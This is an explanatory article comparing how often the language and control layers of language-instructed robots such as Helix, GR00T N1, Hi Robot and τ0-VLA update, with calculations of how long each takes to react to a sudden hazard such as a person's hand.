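# How often a robot's language layer updates, how fast its control loop runs, and the dangers that fall between

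## What are the layers of a robot that takes instructions in language?

A language-instructed robot turns a request such as "bring me the tea" into movement. Robot learning used to produce a separate controller for each robot, task and environment. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the move from that practice to vision-language models (VLMs), which are neural networks trained on images and text from the web. They take images and text as input and produce text or internal features. A VLM has broad knowledge of everyday objects, places and requests, but it is slow for controlling a moving arm. Many robot systems, including Figure's Helix, NVIDIA's GR00T N1 and Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot, therefore run two or more models at different speeds. A slow model interprets the scene and the request, and a fast one moves the joints.

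### From a request to a motor current

The words "bring me the tea" and the current camera images go first to the slow module, usually a VLM, which papers also call "System 2" or "the high-level policy". It outputs the subtask text, a short phrase such as "pick up the mug" that gives the next layer its immediate task. Each phrase covers only a small part of the work, so fetching tea takes a string of them. In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) cut the recorded demonstrations used for training into short skills, such as picking up one piece of lettuce, most of them one to three seconds long.

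The robot needs a rule for when to move from one phrase to the next. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) call this rule the termination condition in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, a Google DeepMind study. They compare three versions: a fixed timer, a detector for whether the robot has finished the subtask, and a duration that the VLM predicts when it writes the phrase. The detector did well consistently, and the predicted duration did worst. For the timer, they recommend 4 to 8 seconds between VLM calls, because more frequent calls use more computation and improved task success very little. They measured only task success, mostly on a simulated tabletop, so their recommendation doesn't show how often a robot near people should reconsider what it is doing.

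A phrase can persist because the slow module has not run again, or because it has run and produced the same phrase. *$\tau_0$-VLA* (2026) illustrates the second case. Its slow module generates a subtask at every inference step, and the arm moves on to something else only if the subtask has changed.

The subtask text then passes to the fast module ("System 1" or "the low-level policy"). This is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a model that takes images, an instruction and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, and produces robot actions. Kadam and Parsa write the division of labour as a product of two probabilities. Without the time indices it reads:

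$$\pi(A \mid I, q, \ell) = \pi_{\text{low}}(A \mid I, q, z)\;\pi_{\text{high}}(z \mid I, \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the user's instruction, $I$ the images, $q$ the robot's state, $z$ the subtask text and $A$ the resulting actions. The instruction appears only in the slow module's factor. If the user says "bring me the tea, and careful, it's very full", the warning reaches the arm only if the slow module writes it into $z$. Otherwise the fast module must rely on the images alone.

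In GR00T N1 and similar "dual-system" models, $z$ is a latent vector instead of text. The slow module passes this list of numbers, which people cannot read directly, to the fast module, and the two are trained together. Kadam and Parsa reserve the word "hierarchical" for designs whose intermediate step people can interpret, such as text or a path drawn on the camera image. Other VLAs are single networks with no such hand-over, although one of them, Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.5}$, still predicts a text subtask before its actions.

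The fast module outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions all predicted from one observation. Each action is typically a set of target joint positions. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, write that chunks typically last 0.5 to 2 seconds, at 10 to 50 actions a second. One of the arms in the Hi Robot experiments needs seven numbers per action, so a half-second chunk at 50 actions a second contains 175 numbers, all based on what the cameras recorded before the first action took effect.

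The arm's electronics may need positions more often than the model supplies them. The robot in *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) is a UR3 industrial arm that takes 125 commands a second, while its VLA predicts 25. Software fills the gap by splitting each 40-millisecond action into five evenly spaced steps. This makes the motion smoother, but the added commands contain no new information about the room.

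Below the models sits ordinary control engineering. A servo loop, running up to 1,000 times a second, compares each joint's commanded position with its measured position and computes a torque, or turning force. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) gives the usual rule:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{command}} - q_{\text{measured}}) - K_d\,\dot{q}_{\text{measured}}$$

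The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward its target, and the second damps the motion in proportion to the joint's speed. An even faster loop turns the torque into motor current, and the hand closes on the mug. These loops correct only position errors, and they do so within milliseconds. The formula has no term for tea or for a person's wrist. Zhang and Deng note that if the arm meets an obstacle, the torque grows with the position error until something gives way or a limit trips.

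### Why designers split the work

The usual explanation is a trade-off between generality and speed. Joint servos need a new target every 20 milliseconds or less, and Zhang and Deng put one pass through a VLA at 50 to 300 milliseconds. Speed depends heavily on model size. Kadam and Parsa cite a comparison in which TinyVLA, with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), takes 14 milliseconds per prediction and OpenVLA, with seven billion, takes 292. RT-2, with 55 billion, made one to three predictions a second from a cloud service. The small models are less general. TinyVLA had no general robot training and learned each task from about 50 demonstrations, and Kadam and Parsa caution that the strongest results of such lightly trained models come from simulation benchmarks, which test far less than real use does.

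Hu and colleagues also give two reasons for separating the layers that don't depend on computing speed. VLAs learn mainly from short recordings, so they handle long tasks badly, and training a VLM to output actions often damages the reasoning it had before. The Hi Robot experiments support this. Shi and colleagues compared their two-layer system with a single model trained on the same data, asking for partial jobs such as clearing away only the yellowish things. The single model often went back to clearing everything. When a human expert typed the subtask texts instead, the fast module carried them out almost without error, which suggests that most failures came from choosing the step rather than performing it.

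"Slow" and "fast" therefore describe the modules' roles, not their sizes. Both halves of Hi Robot start from the same three-billion-parameter VLM. Hu and colleagues found that the size of the slow module hardly mattered once it could reason before answering, whereas a larger fast module clearly helped. Even the gap in speed can be modest. In the pair of models timed in *When to Ask for Help* (2026), the slow one took 458 milliseconds to write a one-sentence subgoal and the fast one took 299.6 milliseconds per control step.

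Shi and colleagues argue that the slow module can run less often because its job is "less sensitive to quick changes in the environment", and the arrangement depends on this assumption. It seems right for choosing the next step, since the mug is still the thing to pick up whether or not somebody has just leaned across the table. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, similarly argue that how quickly a robot must respond depends on the physical process, and that slow planning can coexist with rapid correction of contact as long as the two stay consistent. But a quick change can make a step unsafe to carry out even when it is still the right step.

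### Rate and delay

Engineers state rates in hertz (Hz), meaning times per second. A figure like "10 Hz" can be based on either of two quantities. The update interval is the time between the starts of two successive inferences (runs of the model). The inference latency is the time from taking an observation to having the output computed from it. The two are equal only when a layer starts each run with a fresh image as soon as the previous run ends.

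An imaginary example robot makes the difference easy to compute. Its slow module starts a new inference every second and has a latency of 0.3 seconds. Its fast module starts one every 0.5 seconds, has a latency of 0.1 seconds, and produces chunks of five actions spaced 0.1 seconds apart. Suppose both modules take an image at time zero.

| Time | Action that starts | Time of the image behind it | Age of that image |
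|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | first chunk, action 1 | 0.0 s | 0.1 s |
| 0.2 s | first chunk, action 2 | 0.0 s | 0.2 s |
| 0.3 s | first chunk, action 3 | 0.0 s | 0.3 s |
| 0.4 s | first chunk, action 4 | 0.0 s | 0.4 s |
| 0.5 s | first chunk, action 5 | 0.0 s | 0.5 s |
| 0.6 s | second chunk, action 1 | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |

The arm receives ten actions a second, and the last action in each chunk is based on an image that is half a second old. The subtask text can be based on an even older image, up to 1.3 seconds old, because a phrase computed from the image at time zero arrives at 0.3 seconds and stays in use until the next phrase arrives at 1.3 seconds.

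A layer can also produce frequent but delayed outputs by overlapping its inference runs. If it starts a run every 0.1 seconds and each takes 0.5 seconds, five are under way at any moment. The layer then delivers ten outputs a second, each based on input that is at least half a second old.

Published speeds can mislead on this point. One common figure, the "effective control rate", is the number of usable actions in a chunk divided by the time needed to compute the chunk. For the example robot that gives 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 Hz, although the fast module takes in a new image only twice a second. *vla.simd* (2026) states that this figure measures the supply of actions, not the frequency of feedback. Kadam and Parsa list OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, at 71.4 Hz of throughput with a latency of 0.11 seconds. According to *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark that varies the robot's hardware settings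 in simulation, OpenVLA-OFT's network runs once every eight control steps. It therefore takes in a new image every 0.4 seconds on a robot controlled at 20 Hz, and every 1.6 seconds at 5 Hz.

The benchmark also tested whether fresh images matter more than extra time. OpenVLA-OFT at 5 Hz regained only 0.107 points on a 0-to-1 scale when it got four times as much simulated time for the task. $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 0.929 at 100 Hz under the standard settings, where it replans often, but only 0.490 at the same command rate when it had to execute every chunk to the end. These scores measure task completion in simulation and don't directly measure injuries, but they are fairly strong evidence that a high command rate is a poor substitute for recent observations.

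Designers could make a robot more responsive by starting inferences more often, but *React When You Need To* (2026) explains that this reduces stability, because each switch from one chunk to the next can disturb the motion. It proposes keeping updates sparse while little changes and shortening the interval between them when the scene changes significantly. A shorter interval does not reduce latency, however, and *FASTER* (2026) points out that reaction time, the span from a sudden event to the first robot motion that takes it into account, depends on both the interval and the latency.

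Suppose the example robot takes three seconds to pick up the mug. The slow module runs three times and correctly produces "pick up the mug" each time. Meanwhile, the fast module computes six chunks containing thirty actions, and a 1,000 Hz servo loop makes 3,000 corrections to each joint. If a designer adds a text check (a safety check that reads the subtask text, with or without camera images, and approves, changes or stops it), the check receives the same four harmless words three times. What can go wrong while those words stay the same, and can the text check do anything about it?

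## How often does each layer update in the robots that have been built?

The example robot writes a new phrase every second and computes a new chunk twice a second. Some real robots update at roughly those rates. In others, the slow module runs almost ten times a second and never writes a phrase, so a text check would cover only the instruction the robot started with. A published rate may refer to how often a robot produces words, latent vectors, chunks or motor commands.

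### Helix and its successors

Figure, a company that builds humanoid robots, announced Helix in February 2025. According to the announcement, *Helix*, the slow module is a VLM with seven billion parameters that runs at 7 to 9 Hz, and the fast module has 80 million parameters and runs at 200 Hz. The fast module therefore sends 22 to 29 sets of targets for the arms, hands, head and torso each time the slow module runs.

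The two modules run as separate processes, each on its own graphics processor inside the robot. The slow module condenses the latest camera image, the robot's state and the user's command into a single latent vector, which it writes to shared memory. Every 5 milliseconds, the fast module reads the current vector without waiting for a new one, combines it with the latest image and joint readings, and computes the next targets.

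The vector is always somewhat out of date, because the slow module needs time to compute it. During training, Figure offsets the two modules' inputs in time to match the difference between their latencies on the real robot, so the fast module learns to combine a fresh image with an older vector. This helps it cope with a typical lag but doesn't shorten the lag. If somebody moves a chair into the robot's path, the vector describes the room without the chair until the slow module has processed a new image.

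Figure does not publish the length of this lag or the frame rate of the cameras. If the cameras take 30 pictures a second, six or seven successive outputs at the claimed 200 Hz would use the same picture, although each could still use new joint readings.

In 2026 Figure extended the design from the upper body to the whole robot. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a new bottom layer, "System 0", a network of ten million parameters that keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. Above it, the fast module still produces joint targets at 200 Hz, now also using cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips. Figure gives no rate for Helix 02's slow module, and the original 7 to 9 Hz may not apply to it.

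According to Figure, System 0 ensures that the robot executes every motion "smoothly, safely, and stably", which may be a fair description of its balance. But System 0 receives only the state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base, not camera images. Although it can respond to a shove, it can't detect a child standing in front of the robot.

Figure's main demonstration shows Helix 02 unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes, with 61 actions, or about one every four seconds. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rates and did not say how many attempts the footage took. Figure also doesn't state how many instructions the robot received. If it received only one, it switched to a new action 60 times without a new instruction.

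Helix 2.5 followed in September 2026. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure trained it from scratch on its own data about human behaviour, whereas Helix 02 had started from an existing VLM. After such a large change, the older rates are weak evidence of how often the new model's layers update.

### GR00T N1 and the meaning of 120 Hz

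NVIDIA's GR00T N1 has a similar two-part layout. *GR00T N1* (2025) reports that the VLM runs at 10 Hz on an L40, a data-centre graphics card, and that the fast module generates "closed-loop motor actions" at 120 Hz. Unlike Helix's, its slow module passes on a set of vectors, with 64 for each camera frame and more for the words of the task.

"Closed-loop" normally means that new measurements correct the commands as the motion proceeds. In GR00T N1 this can happen only from one chunk to the next, because the fast module computes 16 actions together. One such computation takes 63.9 milliseconds on the L40, and

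$$\frac{1}{0.0639\ \text{s}} \approx 15.6 \text{ per second}$$

so a single card that works without a break can deliver about 15 new chunks a second at most. The robot still receives 120 commands a second, but at least 105 of them continue a chunk that is already under way.

The actual number of new chunks may be lower. NVIDIA's description of the model says that a chunk contains 16 actions, but not how many of them the robot carries out before it switches to the next chunk. At 120 actions a second, a full chunk lasts 133 milliseconds, so a robot that uses all 16 actions needs only 7.5 new chunks a second. If it uses eight, it needs 15, which is just within the card's capacity. If it uses four, it needs a new chunk every 33 milliseconds, about half the time it takes to compute one.

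These numbers also hold only if the robot computes while it moves. A robot that stopped to compute after every full chunk would spend 133 milliseconds moving and 64 waiting, and would average about 81 actions a second. Dividing the 16 actions by the 0.0639 seconds of computation gives an "effective control rate" of 250 Hz. The same model on the same card can give figures of 7.5, 15, 81, 120 or 250 per second, depending on what one counts.

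A new chunk may not contain new visual information. In Helix, the fast module processes camera images itself. In GR00T N1, it gets joint readings directly but images only through the vectors from the VLM. If the VLM runs at 10 Hz, as NVIDIA reports, the robot gets at most ten new views of the room each second, so some of its 15 chunks must reuse an old one. However, the 63.9 milliseconds may already include a pass through the VLM, since NVIDIA doesn't break the figure down. In that case, each chunk could have its own image and the limit would be 15 views a second, still far below 120.

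A robot's onboard computer may also be slower than an L40. Kadam and Parsa collected the reported speeds of the main VLAs and found that every model with named hardware ran on a desktop or data-centre graphics card or in the cloud. Onboard hardware appeared only where it handled a small part of the work. NVIDIA has at least released the weights of GR00T N1, so anyone can time the model on the computer they intend to use.

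The later versions of GR00T have release notes but no papers. The latest one that Kadam and Parsa list is N1.7, from April 2026, which has a different VLM and a maximum chunk of 40 actions instead of 16. At 120 actions a second, 40 actions would last a third of a second. The robot doesn't have to carry out the whole chunk, but a longer chunk lets it go longer without a new observation. The list of changes gives no new speeds, and the earlier figure of 63.9 milliseconds can't be applied to N1.7 because the fast module has changed too.

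### Features and words

The slow modules in Helix and GR00T N1 refresh latent vectors for the fast modules 7 to 10 times a second, rather than writing an instruction every few seconds. GR00T N1 takes these vectors from a middle layer of the VLM, well before the network would choose words. NVIDIA found that using this layer instead of the last one made the model faster and more successful.

Words enter these systems only as input. Someone types or speaks "Pick up the ketchup", and the system keeps using that instruction until a person or another program replaces it. In Helix, the fast module outputs joint targets and an estimate of what percentage of the task is complete. A program could use this estimate to decide when to send the next instruction.

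The latent vector can change considerably between commands because it depends on the camera images as well as the sentence. Helix therefore produces a new latent vector about every 110 to 140 milliseconds and receives new words whenever someone issues them. Whether a safety check could use the vectors is a separate question.

### Robots that write their own subtasks

The slow module in Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot writes text, producing a new phrase when one second has passed or when the user interacts with the robot. Shi and colleagues mention a completion detector as an alternative, but found that the timer worked well. One second is much shorter than the 4 to 8 seconds that Hu and colleagues recommend, but Hi Robot's skills are also short. A typical skill lasts one to three seconds, so the slow module runs one to three times during it.

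The exception for user interaction lets the robot obey corrections sooner. When somebody says "leave it alone", the software transcribes the speech and starts the slow module at once instead of waiting for the one-second interval to end. The user can later signal that the robot may return to what it was doing. Only language triggers this early start, so if a person silently puts a hand beside the mug, the slow module still runs at its usual time.

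For the fast module, Hi Robot uses $\pi_0$, an earlier VLA from the same company. Kadam and Parsa list $\pi_0$ at 73 milliseconds per chunk on a desktop graphics card, or 86 milliseconds when a mobile robot connects to the card over Wi-Fi, with control at up to 50 Hz. The hardware therefore allows at most about 13 new chunks a second, or 11 over Wi-Fi, but the robot may replan less often.

In practice, update rates can be far below the ceiling. MemER, another hierarchical system, adds a memory of selected past images to a slow module that writes subtasks. According to Kadam and Parsa, it runs the slow module at about 1 Hz and the fast one at only about 2 Hz. These rates give almost exactly the same intervals as the example robot's, so the example is not unusually slow.

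*τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai et al., 2026) explains in more detail what happens when the slow module falls behind. A background program repeatedly computes the next subtask and stores it as a phrase in a cache, a small memory that the control loop can read at any time. The program refreshes the cache about once a second. The control loop runs at about 30 Hz and uses the cached phrase without waiting for a new one. If a decision takes too long or fails, the arm continues with the old phrase.

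Continuing with the old phrase when an update is late is sensible for getting the work done, since a robot that froze at every delay would be useless in a kitchen. But it also means that the fast module responds to a missing update just as it would to one that confirms the old phrase. Cai and colleagues mention no time limit after which a phrase would expire.

Delays are most likely when the slow module has low confidence in the words it has generated. In *τ0-VLA*, the system starts a search if that confidence falls below a threshold. It proposes several possible subtasks, predicts an image of the result of each, and scores those images before committing to a phrase. The search seems to help. With it, the robot completed 7 of 10 room-cleaning trials instead of 5, and 9 of 10 book-sorting trials instead of 6. Ten trials are few, but results improved in all three tasks tested. A designer who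 cares only about finished tasks therefore has a reason to let the text arrive later in situations that are difficult for the model. The figure of "about every 1 s" does not distinguish decisions with search from those without.

The slow module can update on schedule without changing its words. Cai and colleagues give the number of steps and the typical duration of their household tasks, which allows a rough estimate of how long a phrase lasts. Making milk tea takes 13 steps and about 3 minutes, or 14 seconds a step. Cleaning a room takes 25 steps and 8 minutes, or 19 seconds a step. Cooking a tomato and egg stir-fry takes 22 steps and 10 minutes, or 27 seconds a step. If each step has one phrase, the slow module could write the same words more than twenty times in a row while the robot handles a hot pan. These are averages over whole tasks, and individual steps surely vary a lot, but they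 are much longer than the one to three seconds of Hi Robot's skills. Although the two systems refresh their text at the same rate, the text probably changes several times less often in *τ0-VLA*.

### Systems with little published timing

Physical Intelligence's later models separate the layers less clearly. $\pi_{0.5}$ predicts its subtask and its actions with one network, so it produces text that a check could read but has no separate slow module whose rate could be reported. Kadam and Parsa leave it out of their table of speeds. The company's most recent model in their survey, $\pi_{0.7}$ (April 2026), adds images. Cai and colleagues describe a high-level policy that chooses the subtask and a world model (a network that predicts future observations) that then generates an image of the goal for the low-level policy to work toward. The robot keeps acting while the world model generates the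 next image. The survey has no rate for the text or the images.

For Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, Kadam and Parsa report an end-to-end delay of about 250 milliseconds and an effective control rate of 50 Hz. Part of the model runs in the cloud and accounts for less than 160 milliseconds of the delay, and a smaller part runs on the robot. During the full delay, the robot carries out 12 or 13 actions, all from an earlier chunk. If the model's runs don't overlap, the robot gets at most four new chunks a second. The original paper does not describe how the two parts are connected, so it is unclear what passes between them.

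Gemini Robotics 1.5 alternates reasoning in ordinary language with actions, which produces more text to read, but Kadam and Parsa give no rate for it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* presents a VLA that works with an "embodied reasoning" model, which makes the multi-step plans. The company says that users can redirect the robot in everyday language while it acts, and that this makes the system ideal for instructing robots in "volatile, hazardous environments". The page gives no update rates or latencies, which is a serious omission for a claim about hazardous environments because the value of a spoken correction depends on how soon the arm responds.

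### The rates side by side

Kadam and Parsa warn that the speeds in their survey can't be ranked directly, since papers use different units and hardware. The same applies to the table below. "Not given" means the source in the last column gives no value. "Calculated" marks an upper limit derived from the time per chunk, assuming one run ends before the next begins.

| System | What passes between the layers | New text | New latent vectors | New chunks | Motor commands | Source |
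|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | one latent vector | only with a new instruction | 7–9 Hz | not given | 200 Hz | Figure, company claim |
| Helix 02 | latent vectors, then joint targets | not given | not given | not given | 200 Hz joint targets, 1,000 Hz actuator commands | Figure, company claim |
| GR00T N1 | a set of latent vectors | only with a new instruction | 10 Hz | at most about 15 Hz (calculated) | 120 Hz | *GR00T N1*, company paper with public weights |
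| GR00T N1.7 | latent vectors | only with a new instruction | not given | not given; up to 40 actions each | not given | Kadam and Parsa, from release notes |
| Hi Robot | subtask text | after 1 s or when the user interacts | none | at most about 13 Hz (calculated for $\pi_0$) | up to 50 Hz ($\pi_0$) | Shi and colleagues; Kadam and Parsa for $\pi_0$ |
| MemER | subtask text | about 1 Hz | none | about 2 Hz | not given | Kadam and Parsa |
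| τ0-VLA | subtask text in a cache | about 1 Hz, later if a decision is slow | none | not given; 30 actions each | about 30 Hz | Cai and colleagues |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | subtask text inside one network | not given | none | not given | not given | Kadam and Parsa |
| $\pi_{0.7}$ | subtask text and goal images | not given | none | not given | not given | Kadam and Parsa; Cai and colleagues |
| Gemini Robotics | not described | not given | not given | at most about 4 Hz (calculated) | 50 Hz | Kadam and Parsa, from a company paper |
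| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | reasoning in text, mixed with actions | not given | not given | not given | not given | Kadam and Parsa, from a company paper |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | plans from a reasoning model; form not given | not given | not given | not given | not given | Google DeepMind, company claim |

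## How long does a sudden event take to change what the robot does?

Suppose the example robot is reaching for the mug when a child's hand appears beside it. Before the arm can respond, a camera has to record the hand, and a model has to start a run with that image and finish it. The reaction time lasts from the hand's appearance until the arm begins the first new action, and none of the rates in the table above measures that whole interval. During that interval, the servo loop keeps correcting the joints toward targets that the model chose before the hand arrived.

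### The reaction time of a single layer

*FASTER* derives the reaction time of a robot that works in chunks from the inference latency $L$ and the execution time $E$, which is how long the robot spends on the actions it uses from each chunk.

With overlapping inference, the robot computes the next chunk while it carries out the current one, so inferences start $E$ seconds apart. If the hand appears just before an inference starts, it is in the image, and the response comes after $L$. If it appears just after, the robot needs another $E$ to get to the next image, and then $L$ to process it. Sudden events have no fixed relation to the robot's clock, so every delay between these extremes is equally likely:

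$$T_{\text{overlap}} \sim \mathcal{U}(L,\; L+E), \qquad \text{mean } L + \tfrac{1}{2}E$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ stands for a uniform distribution between the two limits.

A simpler robot finishes its chunk, takes an image, and stands still until the next chunk is ready. In the worst case for this stop-and-wait inference, the hand appears just after the image. The robot waits $L$ for a chunk that ignores the hand, spends $E$ carrying it out, takes a new image and waits $L$ again:

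$$T_{\text{wait}} \sim \mathcal{U}(L,\; 2L+E), \qquad \text{mean } \tfrac{3}{2}L + \tfrac{1}{2}E$$

For the fast module of the example robot, $L$ is 0.1 seconds and $E$ is 0.5, so its reaction time is between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds, with a mean of 0.35. The stop-and-wait version would take 0.1 to 0.7 seconds, with a mean of 0.4. The main purpose of overlapping is to remove the pauses. It shortens the mean reaction time by only half a latency, and *FASTER* gives this as a reason not to expect much responsiveness from it.

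The pauses have one advantage for somebody standing near the arm. In the worst case, the stop-and-wait robot moves for only $E$ before responding to the hand, because it stands still during both waits. The overlapping robot moves for all of $L+E$. In the example, that is 0.5 seconds of motion against 0.6, although the overlapping robot reacts sooner.

Both formulas treat latency as constant, but *FASTER* acknowledges that network jitter and competing programs make it vary. The formulas also give only the earliest time the robot could respond, because a model that receives an image of the hand may still produce the same actions as before.

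### Time to first action

The arm doesn't need a whole chunk to start moving differently. *FASTER* therefore measures the time to first action, from sending the observation to receiving the first action the robot can execute. This time equals the latency if the model delivers the chunk all at once, but the robot can start sooner if the model can deliver the early actions first.

Many current VLAs, including $\pi_{0.5}$, generate a chunk by flow matching. They start from random numbers and turn them into actions over several refinement steps, typically ten. Normally all the actions in a chunk go through these steps together, so the robot can't start the first action until the last is ready, even though it may not need the last for more than a second. *FASTER* finishes the first action after one step and sends it to the robot while it continues refining the later ones. This relies on the next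 few centimetres of motion being easier to predict than the motion a second from now, which measurements on $\pi_{0.5}$ and another VLA, X-VLA, support.

The slow VLM part of the network still has to run before the first refinement step, which limits the improvement, as results on two desktop graphics cards show. The RTX 4090 is the faster of the two.

| Model and card | Time to first action, standard | Time to first action, *FASTER* | Mean reaction, stop-and-wait | Mean reaction, overlapping | Mean reaction, *FASTER* |
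|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, RTX 4090 | 80 ms | 62 ms | 170 ms | 130 ms | 112 ms |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, RTX 4060 | 303 ms | 239 ms | 622 ms | 470 ms | 372 ms |
| X-VLA, RTX 4090 | 114 ms | 45 ms | 237 ms | 180 ms | 78 ms |
| X-VLA, RTX 4060 | 400 ms | 129 ms | 799 ms | 600 ms | 229 ms |

The times to first action are measured, but the mean reaction times are calculated from them with the formulas, not by timing an arm's response to actual events. For $\pi_{0.5}$ the gain is modest. On the faster card, the new method would react sooner than ordinary overlapping inference to about two out of three random events, and later to the rest.

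The table also assumes the shortest workable execution time. On the RTX 4090, for instance, $\pi_{0.5}$ carries out three actions of a 50-action chunk, a tenth of a second of motion, before switching to the next chunk. In the same study's two household tasks, putting a drink in a basket and folding a towel, the robot carried out 47 of the 50 actions at 30 a second, because long stretches of one chunk give smoother motion. By the formula for overlapping inference, the worst case is then about 1.6 seconds, even with the faster method. Using 47 actions instead of three adds far more to the delay than the 18 milliseconds saved by computing the chunk faster.

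### When the response has to pass through new text

*FASTER* deals with one layer, and extending its formula to two takes only arithmetic. The results below are calculations for a hypothetical robot, not measurements.

Suppose the fast module has never learned to avoid a hand, so the arm changes course only if the slow module replaces "pick up the mug" with something like "wait". The event first has to get into an image that the slow module uses, which takes up to one update interval $P_s$. The slow module then needs its latency $L_s$ to write the new phrase. The phrase may arrive just after the fast module has started an inference with the old one, which adds up to one fast interval $P_f$, and finally the fast latency $L_f$:

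$$T_{\text{worst}} = P_s + L_s + P_f + L_f = 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.9\ \text{s}$$

On average each wait is half as long, and the latencies stay the same:

$$T_{\text{mean}} = \tfrac{1}{2}P_s + L_s + \tfrac{1}{2}P_f + L_f = 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.15\ \text{s}$$

The fastest possible response takes 0.4 seconds, when neither layer has to wait. Because the total delay includes two uniformly distributed waits, middling delays are more common than very short or very long ones. Still, about 65 percent of events would take more than a second to change the motion, and 16 percent would take more than 1.5 seconds.

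These figures apply when the two layers' clocks drift relative to each other. If both modules always start together on the full second, the new phrase arrives 0.3 seconds later and the fast module always picks it up 0.2 seconds after that. The reaction time then ranges from 0.6 to 1.6 seconds, with a mean of 1.1. Synchronising the layers would cut 0.3 seconds off the worst case without making either model faster, but it would make the best case slower.

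If the fast module can deal with the hand by itself, the earlier figures of 0.6 seconds at worst and 0.35 on average apply. A response through text takes roughly three times as long. Which applies depends on what the fast module learned in training, which can't be determined from the update rates. Neither formula guarantees a response. If the slow module receives an image of the hand and still outputs "pick up the mug", the arm keeps going unless the fast module stops it.

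### Interrupting the current chunk

Most of these delays are waits for the next scheduled inference. An interrupt removes that wait by starting an inference as soon as something changes. Hi Robot runs its slow module immediately when the user speaks. Gao and colleagues note that a robot can combine scheduled replanning with such event triggers.

For the example robot, the benefit of an interrupt depends on which layer it reaches. The table applies only if a detector notices the event instantly and the robot can abandon an inference already running.

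| Path of the response | Fastest | Mean | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast module alone, no interrupt | 0.1 s | 0.35 s | 0.6 s |
| Fast module alone, event starts it at once | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| New text, no interrupt | 0.4 s | 1.15 s | 1.9 s |
| New text, event starts the slow module at once | 0.4 s | 0.65 s | 0.9 s |
| New text, its arrival starts the fast module at once | 0.4 s | 0.9 s | 1.4 s |
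| New text, both interrupts | 0.4 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |

An interrupt can't remove the latencies, so a response through text still takes at least 0.4 seconds. While the models compute, a controller that has immediately discarded the current chunk has no actions left, so it must hold the arm still or bring it to a stop. A controller that follows the old chunk until the new one is ready keeps moving the arm toward the hand. Halting the arm can itself count as a reaction, and it happens much sooner than any new plan.

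*React When You Need To*, from the Technical University of Munich, tested an interrupt on a real robot arm. The model, $\pi_{0.5}$, outputs actions in chunks of 50, and the arm carries them out at 30 actions a second. Between inferences, up to 15 times a second, a small network compares the current camera image with the one used to generate the current chunk and scores how likely it is that the change would have altered the actions. Two high scores in a row start a new inference. The network learned from 40 human demonstrations of each task in a still scene and 160 in a changing one.

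The detector waits for a second score, so at 15 comparisons a second, detection takes about 0.07 to 0.13 seconds. Inference then takes about 0.17 seconds, for a total of 0.23 to 0.3. The total rises to almost half a second if the event happens during an inference, because the detector doesn't run then. Without the interrupt, the robot would use nearly the whole chunk, and a response could take up to 1.8 seconds. In one illustrated trial, the detector detected a moved plate at 6.2 seconds and the new chunk began at 6.4.

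The robot then blends the old chunk with the new one to avoid a jerk, starting entirely with the old actions and gradually shifting to the new. With the study's settings, the new actions outweigh the old ones only after a little over a third of the overlap, which adds about a third of a second if 30 old actions remain. The first altered motion comes quickly, but a full change of course takes longer.

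### Does looking more often help?

An easier remedy would be to replan continually instead of using interrupts. The Munich experiments also tested this, by switching off the detector and fixing the gap between the end of one inference and the start of the next. The arm had to pick up a blue cube and carry it to a plate while a person repeatedly moved a hand into its path. Each row covers 20 trials per stage.

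| Gap between inferences | Picked up the cube | Carried it without touching the hand |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 95% |
| 5 actions (0.17 s) | 15% | 90% |
| 25 actions (0.83 s) | 90% | 0% |
| 45 actions (1.5 s) | 100% | 0% |
| set by the event detector | 100% | 100% |

With short gaps the robot avoided the hand but couldn't grasp the cube, usually because the gripper's tip pushed it aside. It grasped the cube reliably with long gaps, but then hit the hand every time. No fixed gap in the table let the robot both do its task and work safely around a person's hand. A company that tuned this setting for task success in a room where nothing else moved would choose one of the long gaps.

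The detector's perfect score calls for some caution, because the detector learned from demonstrations of the same task with changing conditions. The results don't show how it would score a different kind of hazard. The study covers two tasks on one arm with one VLA. On the second task, placing an object on a plate that a person kept moving away, the detector version succeeded in 85 percent of trials and the best fixed gap in 60 percent.

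Fast computation doesn't solve the grasping problem either. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) describes a small model that needs only 6.1 milliseconds per run, so it can replan at every control step with almost no delay. But when it did, its success rate in simulation fell from about 56 percent to 50.6 percent. The test also shortened the chunks, so replanning may not be the only cause of the drop.

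Li, Han and colleagues (2026) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology made the broadest comparison in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*. They ran $\pi_{0.5}$ on two simulated benchmarks with moving objects and on a real arm that placed objects in a moving cup, caught rolling cans and picked cubes off a conveyor belt. They separately varied the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the model plans, and the execution horizon, which is how much of the plan the robot carries out before it switches to a new one.

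The best prediction horizon was about one second on both benchmarks, which was 25 steps on the one that runs at 25 steps per second and 30 steps on the one that runs at 30. With longer horizons, the robot kept following plans for an object that had since moved.

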